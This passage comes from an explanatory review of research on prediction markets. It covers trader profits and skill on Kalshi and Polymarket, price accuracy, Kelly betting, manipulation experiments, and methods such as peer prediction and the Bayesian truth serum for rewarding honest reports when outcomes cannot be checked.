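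The mistake has grown as the exchange has grown. Through 2023 and 2024, takers in single-name markets lost about as often as they would have if they had placed the same mix of bets in randomly chosen markets. By early 2026 they were losing 10 to 18 percentage points more often than that. Bartlett and O'Hara think growth attracts optimistic takers faster than it attracts capital to bet against them and stay invested until settlement.

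Bartlett and O'Hara found overpricing at every price, but only for Yes contracts and mainly in single-name markets, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found it mainly in cheap contracts. The samples explain much of the difference. The study by Bürgi and colleagues covers many subjects, including the weather, and most of its data come from before traders became enthusiastic about Yes.

### Polymarket's winners

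Kalshi doesn't publish which account made which trade, so these studies can't follow a trader from one market to the next. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain that identifies each account, or wallet. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to study 588 million trades. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders, as makers do, while unsuccessful traders used market orders, which accept the best price available. Three of the study's co-authors told Investments & Wealth Review that about 40% of users made a profit (*Predictably Unprofitable*, 2026).

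The 76.5% may reflect how concentrated trading is, rather than the brilliance of a few traders. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found that the top 1% of maker addresses accounted for 84.1% of the money makers traded. Even if every maker earned the same thin margin on each dollar, a few would still take most of the profits.

A trader can also be right most of the time and lose money. If she pays 85 cents each for contracts that pay $1 and win 80% of the time, she loses 5 cents per contract on average. A study summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* found a similar pattern among small traders, many of whom predicted outcomes correctly more often than not but bought after the price had already adjusted. Automated traders entered more than eight days before settlement on average, compared with about three days for casual traders, and this timing accounted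 for roughly 70% of their advantage.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used the same 588 million trades to test how reliably a trader could copy the winners by buying favourites and avoiding long shots. If every buyer had held until settlement, purchases below 10 cents would have lost 19.35% of the money spent on them, and purchases at 90 cents or more would have earned 0.83%. The estimated loss is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%.

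The result even changes sign depending on how one groups the contracts. Polymarket groups related markets into events, so an election might be one event with a separate market for each candidate. Long shots lost 6.3% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every market equal weight, but gained 4.1% when they gave every event equal weight.

A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose long shots gain 20% in an event with one market and lose 10% in each of the ten markets of another event. The average return is a loss of about 7% across the eleven markets, but a gain of 5% across the two events. On Polymarket, long shots tended to have worse returns in events with many markets and in events where people spent the most on them. Long shots clearly lost money in politics and cryptocurrency markets, but there was no such pattern in sports.

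A habit of buying favourites did not identify good traders either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy favourites went on to earn less from them than other buyers did. The accounts most inclined to buy long shots did about as badly on them as everyone else. Long shots lost money even for makers, the buyers who posted their own offers.

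### Telling skill from luck

Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung give more credit to traders' knowledge in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026). They studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reported that they classed 3.14% of the accounts as skilled. The Jerusalem Post reported that this group accounts for most price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect new information.

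Profit alone is a poor test of skill. Someone who stakes $1 million on one election at even odds and wins is among the top earners, but flipping a coin would have given them a 50% chance of picking the same side. Someone who makes a thousand small bets at even odds and wins 560 of them may have earned much less, but flipping a coin for each bet would produce at least that many wins less than once in 10,000 attempts.

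Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore compared the direction of traders' actual trades with random directions, LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?*. A test of this kind keeps an account's trades but repeatedly randomizes whether each was a purchase or a sale, which shows how well the account could have done by luck in the same markets. If the real trades beat nearly all the random versions, luck is an unlikely explanation. By this standard, only 12% of the top earners counted as skilled, crypto.news reported.

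With so many accounts, some will pass almost any test by luck. If 1.72 million people each made ten bets at even odds by tossing a coin, about 1,700 of them would win all ten. The economists therefore checked the same accounts on a different set of events. LeCompte reports that 44% of the skilled traders still counted as skilled, while about 60% of the lucky winners went on to lose money. If the skilled label didn't predict later results, only about 3% would be expected to keep it, so 44% is strong evidence that some traders have a lasting advantage. Some of the traders who lost the label may have been lucky the first time, and others may have lost their advantage or made too few later trades to prove it.

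The study described in IAQF's *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), a seminar notice from an association for quantitative finance, credits a knowledgeable minority of traders with the market's accuracy. According to the abstract, these traders react to public news when it arrives, remove mismatches between prices, and trade against the crowd's behavioural mistakes. Reacting to news requires some understanding of the event. Removing a price mismatch requires only arithmetic. For example, buying Yes at 60 cents and No at 36 costs 96 cents and is certain to pay $1. Trading against the crowd's mistakes requires a good idea of how other people bet, and by including it the study counts exploiting bias as part of these traders' skill.

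### How far the studies disagree

Akey and colleagues describe winners who supply offers for other people to accept (makers), while Gómez-Cram and colleagues describe a minority who push prices in the right direction. Much of this difference arises because the first group studied who makes money and the second looked for trades that luck can't explain. A maker can earn a lot from a thin margin on very high volume, while a skilled forecaster who bets small amounts may earn very little.

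The second study also treats market makers as a separate group, which makes up 0.1% of accounts. According to LeCompte, market makers and skilled traders together made more than 30% of profits. A large part of the remaining profits presumably went to people whose results the test couldn't distinguish from luck.

The studies disagree about how long success lasts. Akey and colleagues find that monthly performance is only modestly persistent, and they suspect that even this reflects sample selection more than skill. If people who start losing stop trading, comparing one month's winners with the next month's leaves out many whose luck has turned, which makes performance look more persistent than it is. The 44% figure would have the same weakness if it ignored skilled traders who had left.

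Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to account for the largest winners. Gómez-Cram and colleagues doubt that insiders explain the accuracy of the whole market. They flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and became inactive after it. These accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, according to crypto.news, but they were active in too few events to account for that accuracy.

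Insiders may still matter a great deal in particular markets. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, a report by an anti-corruption research group, found unusually strong signs of inside information in political markets where a small group of people decides the outcome. The signs were clearest in markets on military action. This is compatible with the other two studies, because a trader can make a large profit betting on one air strike without ranking near the top in total profit.

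### What trading records can't show

One trader can use several wallets, and several people can share one, so a wallet's record isn't necessarily one person's record. A skilled trader who spreads her bets over ten wallets may look like ten mediocre traders, and a persistent loser who opens a new wallet every month has no long record of losses in any one wallet.

Some of the trades aren't real bets either. In wash trading, people trade between accounts they control to make a market look active. Yash Kanoria, a co-author of a Columbia University study of wash trading on Polymarket, said that it adds no information to the market (Fortune, 2025). Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tried to limit the problem by excluding buyers who dealt mostly with a few other wallets, which removed nearly 18% of all wallets but only about 4% of the money spent.

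The records can also give a wrong idea of what a trader stood to gain. The Polymarket data used by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe omit some of the ways contracts enter and leave a wallet, so they don't show everything a trader holds. They also leave out bets on other exchanges. A company that would suffer from a new tariff might buy Yes on the tariff at a poor price as insurance, and in the data it would look the same as an over-optimistic gambler.

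What a trader knows is even harder to observe. Two people could each have posted an offer to sell Yes at 69 cents in the Bezos market, one because they had heard about the family's plans and the other knowing only that people overpay for Yes in markets about celebrities. The exchange would record the same price, side and profit for both, and a study would list both as makers who gained from takers. The models simplify by treating takers as informed and makers as uninformed, but traders in a real order book need not fit those roles.

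Bürgi and colleagues have explained the same Kalshi trades in two ways. In 2025 they described makers as relatively well-informed traders who may be slightly too optimistic, which would mean makers are paid for what they know. In the 2026 version, makers are just people with less extreme beliefs than takers, so they are paid mainly for waiting patiently while takers overpay.

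## Can prices stay accurate when many traders are biased?

A market price can be accurate even if most traders are biased, because some traders influence it more than others. A few unbiased traders may have enough money to keep the price near the right value whatever everyone else does. Or accurate traders may win money from inaccurate ones over many bets, which gives them more influence over later prices.

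### When a few traders set the price

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and 900 fans who want it to happen each spend $10 on Yes, whatever the price. At 60 cents, their $9,000 buys 15,000 contracts. Other traders must take the other side by paying 40 cents for each No, or $6,000 in total. If three unbiased traders together have $6,000 and will bet it, the price stays close to 60 cents, even though the fans outnumber them 300 to 1. If the three together have only $3,000, the price rises to 75 cents, because $9,000 of Yes and $3,000 of No are then the same number of contracts.

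Economists call this the marginal trader hypothesis. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested it on Kalshi's 2024 election markets, using records that Kalshi supplied. Of the traders, 86% were men and half were under 30. Critics had argued that the traders were too unlike voters for the prices to be reliable.

| Number of trades | Share of traders | Return per dollar traded | Share of party-aligned purchases favouring Republicans |
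|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | −55.9% | 27.7% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | −9.6% | 53.4% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | −9.5% | 53.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | −1.6% | 60.7% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | +1.5% | 65.9% |

The returns partly reflect which side each group took, because Republicans won. A better test of bias is whether people bet on the party they support. Crane and Strumpf couldn't see traders' politics, so they inferred them from the vote in each trader's home zip code. Among people who made a single trade, they estimate that Republicans put 6.8 percentage points more of their money on Republican outcomes than Democrats did. Among those who made more than 100 trades, the difference was close to zero.

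These heavy traders accounted for 93% of the money traded, counting both purchases and sales. They supplied only about 63% of the money spent on buying party-aligned contracts, and other traders supplied the remaining 37%. Most of the heavy traders' money came from people who held both sides of a contract, much as makers do, and who may have had no opinion about the election. The heavy traders who bet mostly one way still showed a partisan difference of about 5 points.

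If unbiased traders need money to correct a price, limiting how much each trader can bet should make prices less accurate. PredictIt, a smaller exchange, capped each trader at $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats, but this comparison covers only 239 people.

### How accurate were the prices?

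Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts from the last month of the 2024 presidential race by their average squared error, so lower scores are better. Polymarket scored 0.166, Kalshi 0.185 and PredictIt 0.219, while three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This ranking fits the hypothesis, but it depends almost entirely on one outcome. The exchanges without a cap gave Trump a 57% to 60% chance, the models gave him about 50%, and he won. If he had lost, a steady forecast of 57% would have scored 0.325, while a forecast of 50% would still have scored 0.25. The higher forecast was better only if his true chance was above about 53.5%, and one election can't establish that.

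Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but those results aren't independent, because polls often err in the same direction across states. Kalshi did worse than the FiveThirtyEight model in 24 races for the House of Representatives. Those contracts opened six days before the election and attracted only $236,000 in total, so traders had little to gain by correcting the prices.

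*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the campaign. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites that study as evidence that the most visible exchange, which also had the deepest trading, was the least accurate. That exchange seems to be Polymarket, though Crane and Strumpf rank it first in the presidential race.

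The choice of contracts may explain some of the disagreement. Kalshi's score was 0.041 across all 56 state and district presidential contests, most of which were nearly certain, but a worse 0.182 in the seven battleground states. An exchange that lists harder questions will score worse even if its traders are equally good. Crane and Strumpf avoid this problem by comparing exchanges on the same contests and days, but they cover far fewer contracts.

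Another test is calibration, meaning that contracts trading at 70 cents should pay out 70% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices on both exchanges were too close to 50 cents. Le corrects a price by raising the odds it implies to a power, which is 1.83 for Kalshi's political contracts about a week before they close. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, which the correction changes to about 4.7 to 1, a probability of roughly 83%. Weather prices, by contrast, were too far from 50 cents during the contracts' last two days.

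Le's results also count against the idea that big traders correct political prices. On Kalshi, the prices of political trades of more than 100 contracts were less well calibrated than those of single-contract trades. The evidence for this pattern on Polymarket was weak, and large trades don't necessarily come from the heavy traders whom Crane and Strumpf studied.

### How accurate traders gain influence

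Even if no unbiased trader starts with enough money to set the price, accurate traders may acquire it. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) show how this works when everyone follows the Kelly criterion. Traders who follow this rule size their bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes it grow as fast as possible in the long run.

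Suppose Yes costs m, as a fraction of a dollar, and a trader believes the chance is p, which is higher than m. The rule tells her to spend a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on Yes. If she believes 0.7 and the price is 0.5, she spends 40%. She ends with 1.4 times her wealth if she wins and 0.6 times if she loses. In general, the bet multiplies her wealth by

p/m if the event happens, and (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

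The same formulas apply to someone who thinks Yes is too expensive and buys No.

The traders bet only against each other, so their total wealth can't change. Let w be a trader's share of that total. If the event happens, her new share is w × p/m, and everyone's new shares must still add up to 1. This is possible only if

m = the sum of w × p over all traders.

The price is therefore the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. The change in a trader's share of wealth from w to w × p/m also follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence. Her share w acts as the prior probability that her forecast is the right one, p is the probability she gave to what happened, and m is the market's probability for it.

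Suppose Ann always believes 0.7, Ben always believes 0.5, and they start with equal wealth, so the price is 60 cents. Each time the event happens, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's rises by a factor of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Each time it doesn't, the ratio falls by a factor of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the true chance is 0.7, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082 per bet.

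Over 50 bets this adds up to about 4.1, so Ann typically ends with about 61 times as much as Ben, and the price is close to 70 cents even though neither of them has changed their mind. But Ann finishes slightly behind if the event happens only 30 times instead of the expected 35, and the chance of 30 or fewer is about 8%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a bound on the market's loss for any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster's loss on each question is the natural logarithm of one divided by the probability assigned to what happened. The market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of wealth. If the best trader starts with 1%, the difference is at most about 4.6, whether there are 50 questions or 5,000, and nobody has to know in advance who the best trader is. The market can still be badly wrong if every trader is.

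### When wealth doesn't reach the accurate traders

An accurate trader can still go broke by betting too much. Suppose Ann correctly believes that an event has a probability of 0.7, and the market price is 0.5. If she bets 90% of her wealth each time she gets such an opportunity, every loss leaves her with a tenth of what she had. Her wealth shrinks over time, even though each bet has a positive expected profit.

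The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that markets favour traders with accurate beliefs if people are equally patient and can trade claims on every relevant event. A patient trader with worse beliefs may outlast an accurate one who spends her winnings. If people can't trade some of the relevant claims, markets may not favour accurate traders even when everyone is equally patient.

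The process can also fail if new biased traders arrive faster than existing ones lose their money, as Bartlett and O'Hara suspect has happened on Kalshi.

Selection is also slow when questions are rare. Fifty presidential elections take 200 years. A trader can build up wealth faster by betting on other subjects, but then success in sports markets may let her influence election prices even if she has no insight into elections. Selection is also slow for questions about unlikely events, even if they come up often. If the true chance is 1%, the log wealth of a trader who believes 1% grows on average by only about 0.003 more per bet than that of a trader who believes 2%. She would need about 1,300 bets to gain the advantage that Ann gained in 50, even though her rival's estimate is double the true chance.

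### Why a price need not equal the average belief

Whether the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief depends on how people bet. A Kelly bettor bets more when she disagrees more with the price. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) instead considers risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets. Each spends her whole budget on whichever side looks cheap, whether she disagrees with the price by 1 point or 40.

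In Manski's model, if traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, the price equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. When Yes costs 75 cents and No costs 25 cents, for example, three-quarters of the money buys Yes and one-quarter buys No, so traders buy equal numbers of each.

This leaves the average belief very uncertain. In October 2002, a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by the following June traded at 75 cents. Under Manski's assumptions, the traders' average belief could have been anywhere from about 56% to 94%. It would be near the bottom of that range if three-quarters of them put the chance just above 75% and the rest put it near zero. For a price of m, the range runs from m² to 2m − m².

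The two models can give different prices for the same beliefs. Suppose people with 75% of the money put the chance of an event at 80%, and the others put it at 10%. Kelly bettors would set the price at the money-weighted average of these beliefs, 62.5 cents, while Manski's traders would set it at 75 cents. So the price can be wrong even if people's errors cancel out on average.

### Moving towards the price instead of the truth

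*When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (Mantovani and Filippin, 2026) directly compares prices with beliefs in a laboratory experiment with 440 participants. Groups of 11 traded an asset that paid 100 if most of the marbles in a hidden urn were blue, and nothing otherwise. Each trader had a private clue about the number of blue marbles. At least two clues were conclusive in every round, so a price that reflected all the clues would have been 0 or 100.

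When participants could see each other's offers and trade continuously, closing prices went only about as far as the average belief that the clues justified, which was between about 29 and 71 depending on the urn. When everyone had to submit orders before seeing a price, prices stayed nearer to 50. Grouping people by their attitude to risk made no detectable difference, although the theory predicts one.

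Trading also made the average participant's beliefs less accurate. People whose clues proved that the asset was worthless put the chance of a blue majority at 4% before trading. After continuous trading, they put it at 13%, which was closer to the market price.

Such deference can make accurate traders gain influence more slowly. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that moving an estimate partway towards the price is equivalent to betting a fraction of the Kelly amount. If the price is 50 cents and Ann moves her 70% estimate four-fifths of the way towards it, she bets as if she believed 54%. After 50 such bets, she would typically have about 4 times her original wealth, compared with 61 times if she had trusted her own estimate.

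### Pushing prices on purpose

Someone who wants to influence the public or a decision-maker may be willing to lose money to move a price. Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested whether this makes prices less accurate in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). In some of their laboratory markets, half the traders had an extra incentive to push the price up. These traders made higher offers, but the others changed the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as it was without the incentive.

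Attempts to manipulate a price could even make it more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market where other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants. They adjust for the push they expect, and because they can profit from any mispricing that remains, they have more reason to become informed. This requires people who can find out the truth and have enough money to trade on it.

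Small markets may not have enough unbiased traders to keep prices accurate. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people mostly trade with play money, to one of three groups. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in one group and down by 5 in another, and left the third alone. They excluded any market where moving the price would have cost more than 200 units of play money, worth $2 when donated to charity.

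The effects were still visible after 60 days. Other traders reversed part of each push, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly afterwards. Prices were harder to manipulate when markets had more traders and more activity, and when Metaculus, another forecasting site, had a forecast for the same question. A follow-up experiment with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

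Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations suggest why manipulation can have a lasting effect on prices. With 11 cautious traders whose probability estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, trading reverses only about 40% of a manipulator's price change, because nobody wants to risk enough money to reverse the rest. Traders reverse even less if they also treat the new price as evidence. The field results probably understate how well large exchanges resist manipulation, since the Manifold markets averaged only 27 traders and were cheap to move by design.

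Observers may also mistake an honest bet for manipulation. Before the 2024 election, one trader bet more than $30 million on Trump on Polymarket, and some people suspected the trader of trying to create momentum. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) points out that the trader was set to make almost $50 million and had moved prices towards the eventual outcome. The profit makes manipulation less plausible, but it doesn't show that the earlier price was wrong.

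Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even if the price is accurate. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation, because they relied too little on the market's information.

### When the person with the information trades late

A shared bias can also survive without a manipulator. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with a difference of 0.9 points in markets on outside events.

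The optimism came from other traders. The overpricing appeared even when the person whose goal it was never traded, but not when the question was about something the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill. Almost all the markets about personal goals opened at the default price of 50% and weren't overpriced at that point. On the first day, traders lowered prices in markets on outside events towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but they barely moved prices in markets about people's goals.

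Much of the correction came late, from the person whose goal the market was about. That person's orders supplied 38% of the price's eventual movement towards the outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. The person is an unusual kind of informed trader because they control the outcome and usually also report it, which decides how the market settles.

When Chen and colleagues used earlier markets to correct later prices for the crowd's optimism, the forecasts improved by only 1.5%. The correction could lower prices that were too high on average, but it couldn't identify which people would reach their goals.

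## What can be rewarded when nobody will ever learn the answer?

Traders who correct a biased price make money because an outcome eventually shows who was right. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives several reasons why rewards cannot always depend on an outcome. There may be no objective measure of a product's quality. How often the product breaks down can be measured objectively, but only its owners know the figure. A member of an admissions committee who can veto a student can make her own negative rating come true. Some outcomes arrive too late to motivate anyone today.

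An organiser who will never learn the answer can only pay everyone a flat fee or compare each person's report with other people's. The simplest comparison pays people for agreeing, which recreates Keynes's beauty contest. Miller and colleagues give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller who has an excellent record. She expects the next buyer to be happy, so she won't report the problem if she is paid for agreeing.

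### Two children and a clown

Better-designed payments can make honesty worthwhile, but they usually make some other strategy worthwhile too. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) shows the difficulty with an experiment built around a Halloween story. Two children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each child gets either M&M's or gummy bears, and the chance of M&M's is 20% at a type A house and 70% at a type B house. Neither child sees what the other got. A clown then asks each of them which candy they received, and pays them as follows.

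| | Other child reports M&M's | Other child reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| You report M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| You report gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A child who gets M&M's has some evidence that the house is type B, so she puts the chance that the other child also got them at 58.9%. If the other child is honest, a child with M&M's expects about 92 cents for telling the truth and 67 cents for lying, while a child with gummy bears expects 90 cents and 57 cents. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays 91 cents on average.

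But suppose both children always say "M&M's", whatever they received. Each gets $1.50, and a child who switched to "gummy bears" would get only 30 cents. This is also an equilibrium, and it pays far more than honesty, but the clown learns nothing about the house. Always saying "gummy bears" is a third equilibrium, which pays $1.20. Gao, Mao and colleagues note that equilibria like these are unavoidable when reports are compared only with each other. If each person's pay depends on just one other report, at least one equilibrium with uninformative reports always pays more than honesty.

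### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' method, called peer prediction, treats a report as a forecast of what somebody else will report. In their example, a product is equally likely to have high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% if it is low, so 65% of buyers are satisfied overall. A dissatisfied buyer still thinks there is a 54% chance that another buyer was satisfied, so she would claim to be satisfied if the organiser paid her for agreeing with that buyer.

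Under peer prediction, the buyer reports only her own experience, and the organiser uses the figures above to convert her report into a forecast, so she doesn't have to calculate anything. "Dissatisfied" becomes a 54% chance that another buyer will report being satisfied, and "satisfied" becomes a 71% chance. The organiser then picks another buyer and scores the forecast against that buyer's report, using a proper scoring rule. With the quadratic score, a dissatisfied buyer who pretends to be satisfied submits a forecast of 71% when she believes 54%, which lowers her expected score by about 0.17², or 0.03. She does best by telling the truth, provided the other buyer does too.

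The method depends on everyone, including the organiser, starting from the same probabilities. If a buyer privately thinks that most products of this type are bad, neither 54% nor 71% matches her real forecast, and the closer one may belong to the wrong report.

Peer prediction doesn't remove the empty equilibria either. If every buyer always says "satisfied", the 71% forecast is always scored against "satisfied" and pays 0.92, while honest buyers average 0.78. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) states that truth-telling typically isn't the equilibrium with the highest expected payoff.

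### The Bayesian truth serum

An organiser rarely knows the probabilities that peer prediction requires. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed a way to do without them, the Bayesian truth serum. It asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Her score is

ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j).

Here k is the answer she gave, x_j is the share of people who gave answer j, y_j is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_j is her own prediction of it. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The positive number α sets the weight of the second part.

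The first part encourages honesty because people's opinions affect how they expect others to answer. In the product example, satisfied buyers predict that 71% of buyers will be satisfied, while dissatisfied buyers predict 54%. A dissatisfied buyer therefore thinks other people underestimate how common dissatisfaction is. She still thinks most buyers are satisfied, but if a very large number of buyers answer honestly, she expects a score from the first part of about 0.15 for saying "dissatisfied" and −0.19 for saying "satisfied".

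The organiser no longer needs to know the starting probabilities, but the respondents must still share them, and each must treat her own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks her taste is unusual for reasons that apply only to her has no grounds to expect it to be surprisingly common. The original version also needs a very large group.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose an answer instead of to pay people. Its rule picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say "yes", but on average they predict that 75% will. "No" gets 40% of the votes and was predicted to get 25%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

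To see why this works, suppose people know that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't, but don't know which is the case. Their predictions will fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the predictions, which shows that Philadelphia isn't the capital. Majority voting would have produced a yes in both cases. The few people who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that most others will get it wrong, and that knowledge helps correct the result.

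The rule assumes that people have a roughly correct and shared idea of how the vote would split under each possible answer. The economist Aurelien Baillon, quoted in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, says that if people have no idea and guess at random, their predictions average 50% and the rule picks the majority's answer.

Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a close vote. It also helped with a bias that art professionals share. Since most artworks are cheap, these professionals tend to guess low when they don't recognise one. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule needed only about 25% of the votes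 to class a work as expensive.

People who care which answer wins can also manipulate the result through their predictions. In the Philadelphia example, someone who wants "yes" to win can predict that nobody will choose it. If slightly more than a fifth of respondents did this, the average prediction for "yes" would fall below 60% and the rule would pick "yes". Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to the Bayesian truth serum.

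### Do people answer honestly?

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested the Halloween game on nearly 2,000 people recruited online. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds without talking, but players saw a summary of the others' earlier reports. With the payments in the table above, the share of games in which everyone always reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of games ended with everyone reporting honestly.

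Changing the payments discouraged collusion but didn't make groups honest. When agreeing on either candy paid $1.50, 36% of games settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy, and fewer than 4% settled on honesty. In another version, agreeing on one answer paid 15 cents while honesty paid an average of 50 cents. Hardly any groups agreed on a single answer, but no group became honest. In every version, more than a few players told the truth throughout, but there were too few of them to make a whole group honest.

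A comparison group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round. This suggests that the payments gave people a reason to look for strategies they would otherwise have ignored. However, reading the name of a candy takes little effort, while somebody paid a flat fee to grade a long essay might not read it. The result is therefore weak evidence about work that is tedious to do honestly.

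The Bayesian truth serum has done better in surveys. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items didn't exist. Claiming to recognise the invented items lowered people's scores heavily, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the serum was used. It was probably harder for these respondents to settle on the same uninformative answers, because they weren't playing repeatedly with the same few people and watching what they did.

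*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online polling platform and found that peer prediction could perform about as well. This suggests peer prediction can be accurate in ordinary use, but it doesn't show what people would do if they had more to gain by coordinating.

### Checking a few answers

Most organisers can find out the truth occasionally. A teacher who can't grade all thousand essays in a class, for example, can still grade fifty. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that such checks can work better alone than alongside peer prediction, even though adding peer prediction would mean that every report is compared with something.

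Students who grade each other's essays can quickly see features other than quality, such as length or the number of grammatical mistakes. If they all base their grades on length, they will agree with each other at least as well as if they had read the essays, and with less work. A scoring formula that uses only the grades can't distinguish agreement about length from agreement about quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no such formula can guarantee that honest, careful grading is the most rewarding equilibrium, unless the organiser knows the distribution of careful grades in advance.

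Peer prediction can increase the number of checks a teacher needs. Suppose students grade essays, and reading one takes effort worth 1 point to a student. If the teacher checks the essay, a careful grade earns 10 points more than one based on length. Without peer prediction, if the teacher gives a flat number of points for unchecked essays, reading is worthwhile once the chance of a check reaches 10%, whatever the other students do.

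Suppose peer prediction sets the reward for unchecked essays. Each student gets 4 points if everyone grades by length and 3 if everyone reads, because careful readers sometimes disagree. A student who reads while everyone else grades by length gets 1. The teacher has to check about 18% of essays for the class to be better off reading than grading by length. To persuade one student to read when nobody else does, she has to check about 31%, because the checks must also make up for the 3 points the student loses by disagreeing with classmates.

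The proof covers every method Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown knew of that works without knowing the probabilities in advance, though some only under an extra condition on the scoring rule. It leaves out the original versions of peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum. It also assumes that the organiser loses nothing by awarding points and that the checkers are unbiased. If the teacher's assistants favour long essays, checking rewards students for favouring them too. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had used a system of checks with flat payments in a large class for three years, and say it worked well.

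### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay traders even if nobody ever learns the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and announce a probability. After each forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome, so if it is 80%, each Yes contract pays 80 cents. As in Hanson's market scoring rule, traders earn money by improving on the forecast before theirs, but here a forecast is an improvement if it is closer to the final forecast. The last few traders get a flat fee instead.

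The flat fee is meant to stop traders from misreporting their beliefs to influence the final forecast. A trader who believes 60% might announce 80% to pull the final forecast upwards, which could work if only one more person traded after her. If many more people bring independent evidence, they will push the final forecast close to 0% or 100% whatever she says, making it a good substitute for the truth. The organiser therefore uses the final forecast to score only those who traded long enough before the end, and pays the rest a flat fee. To score an average of 40 traders and pay a flat fee to the last 10, the organiser would close the market with a probability of 2% after each forecast.

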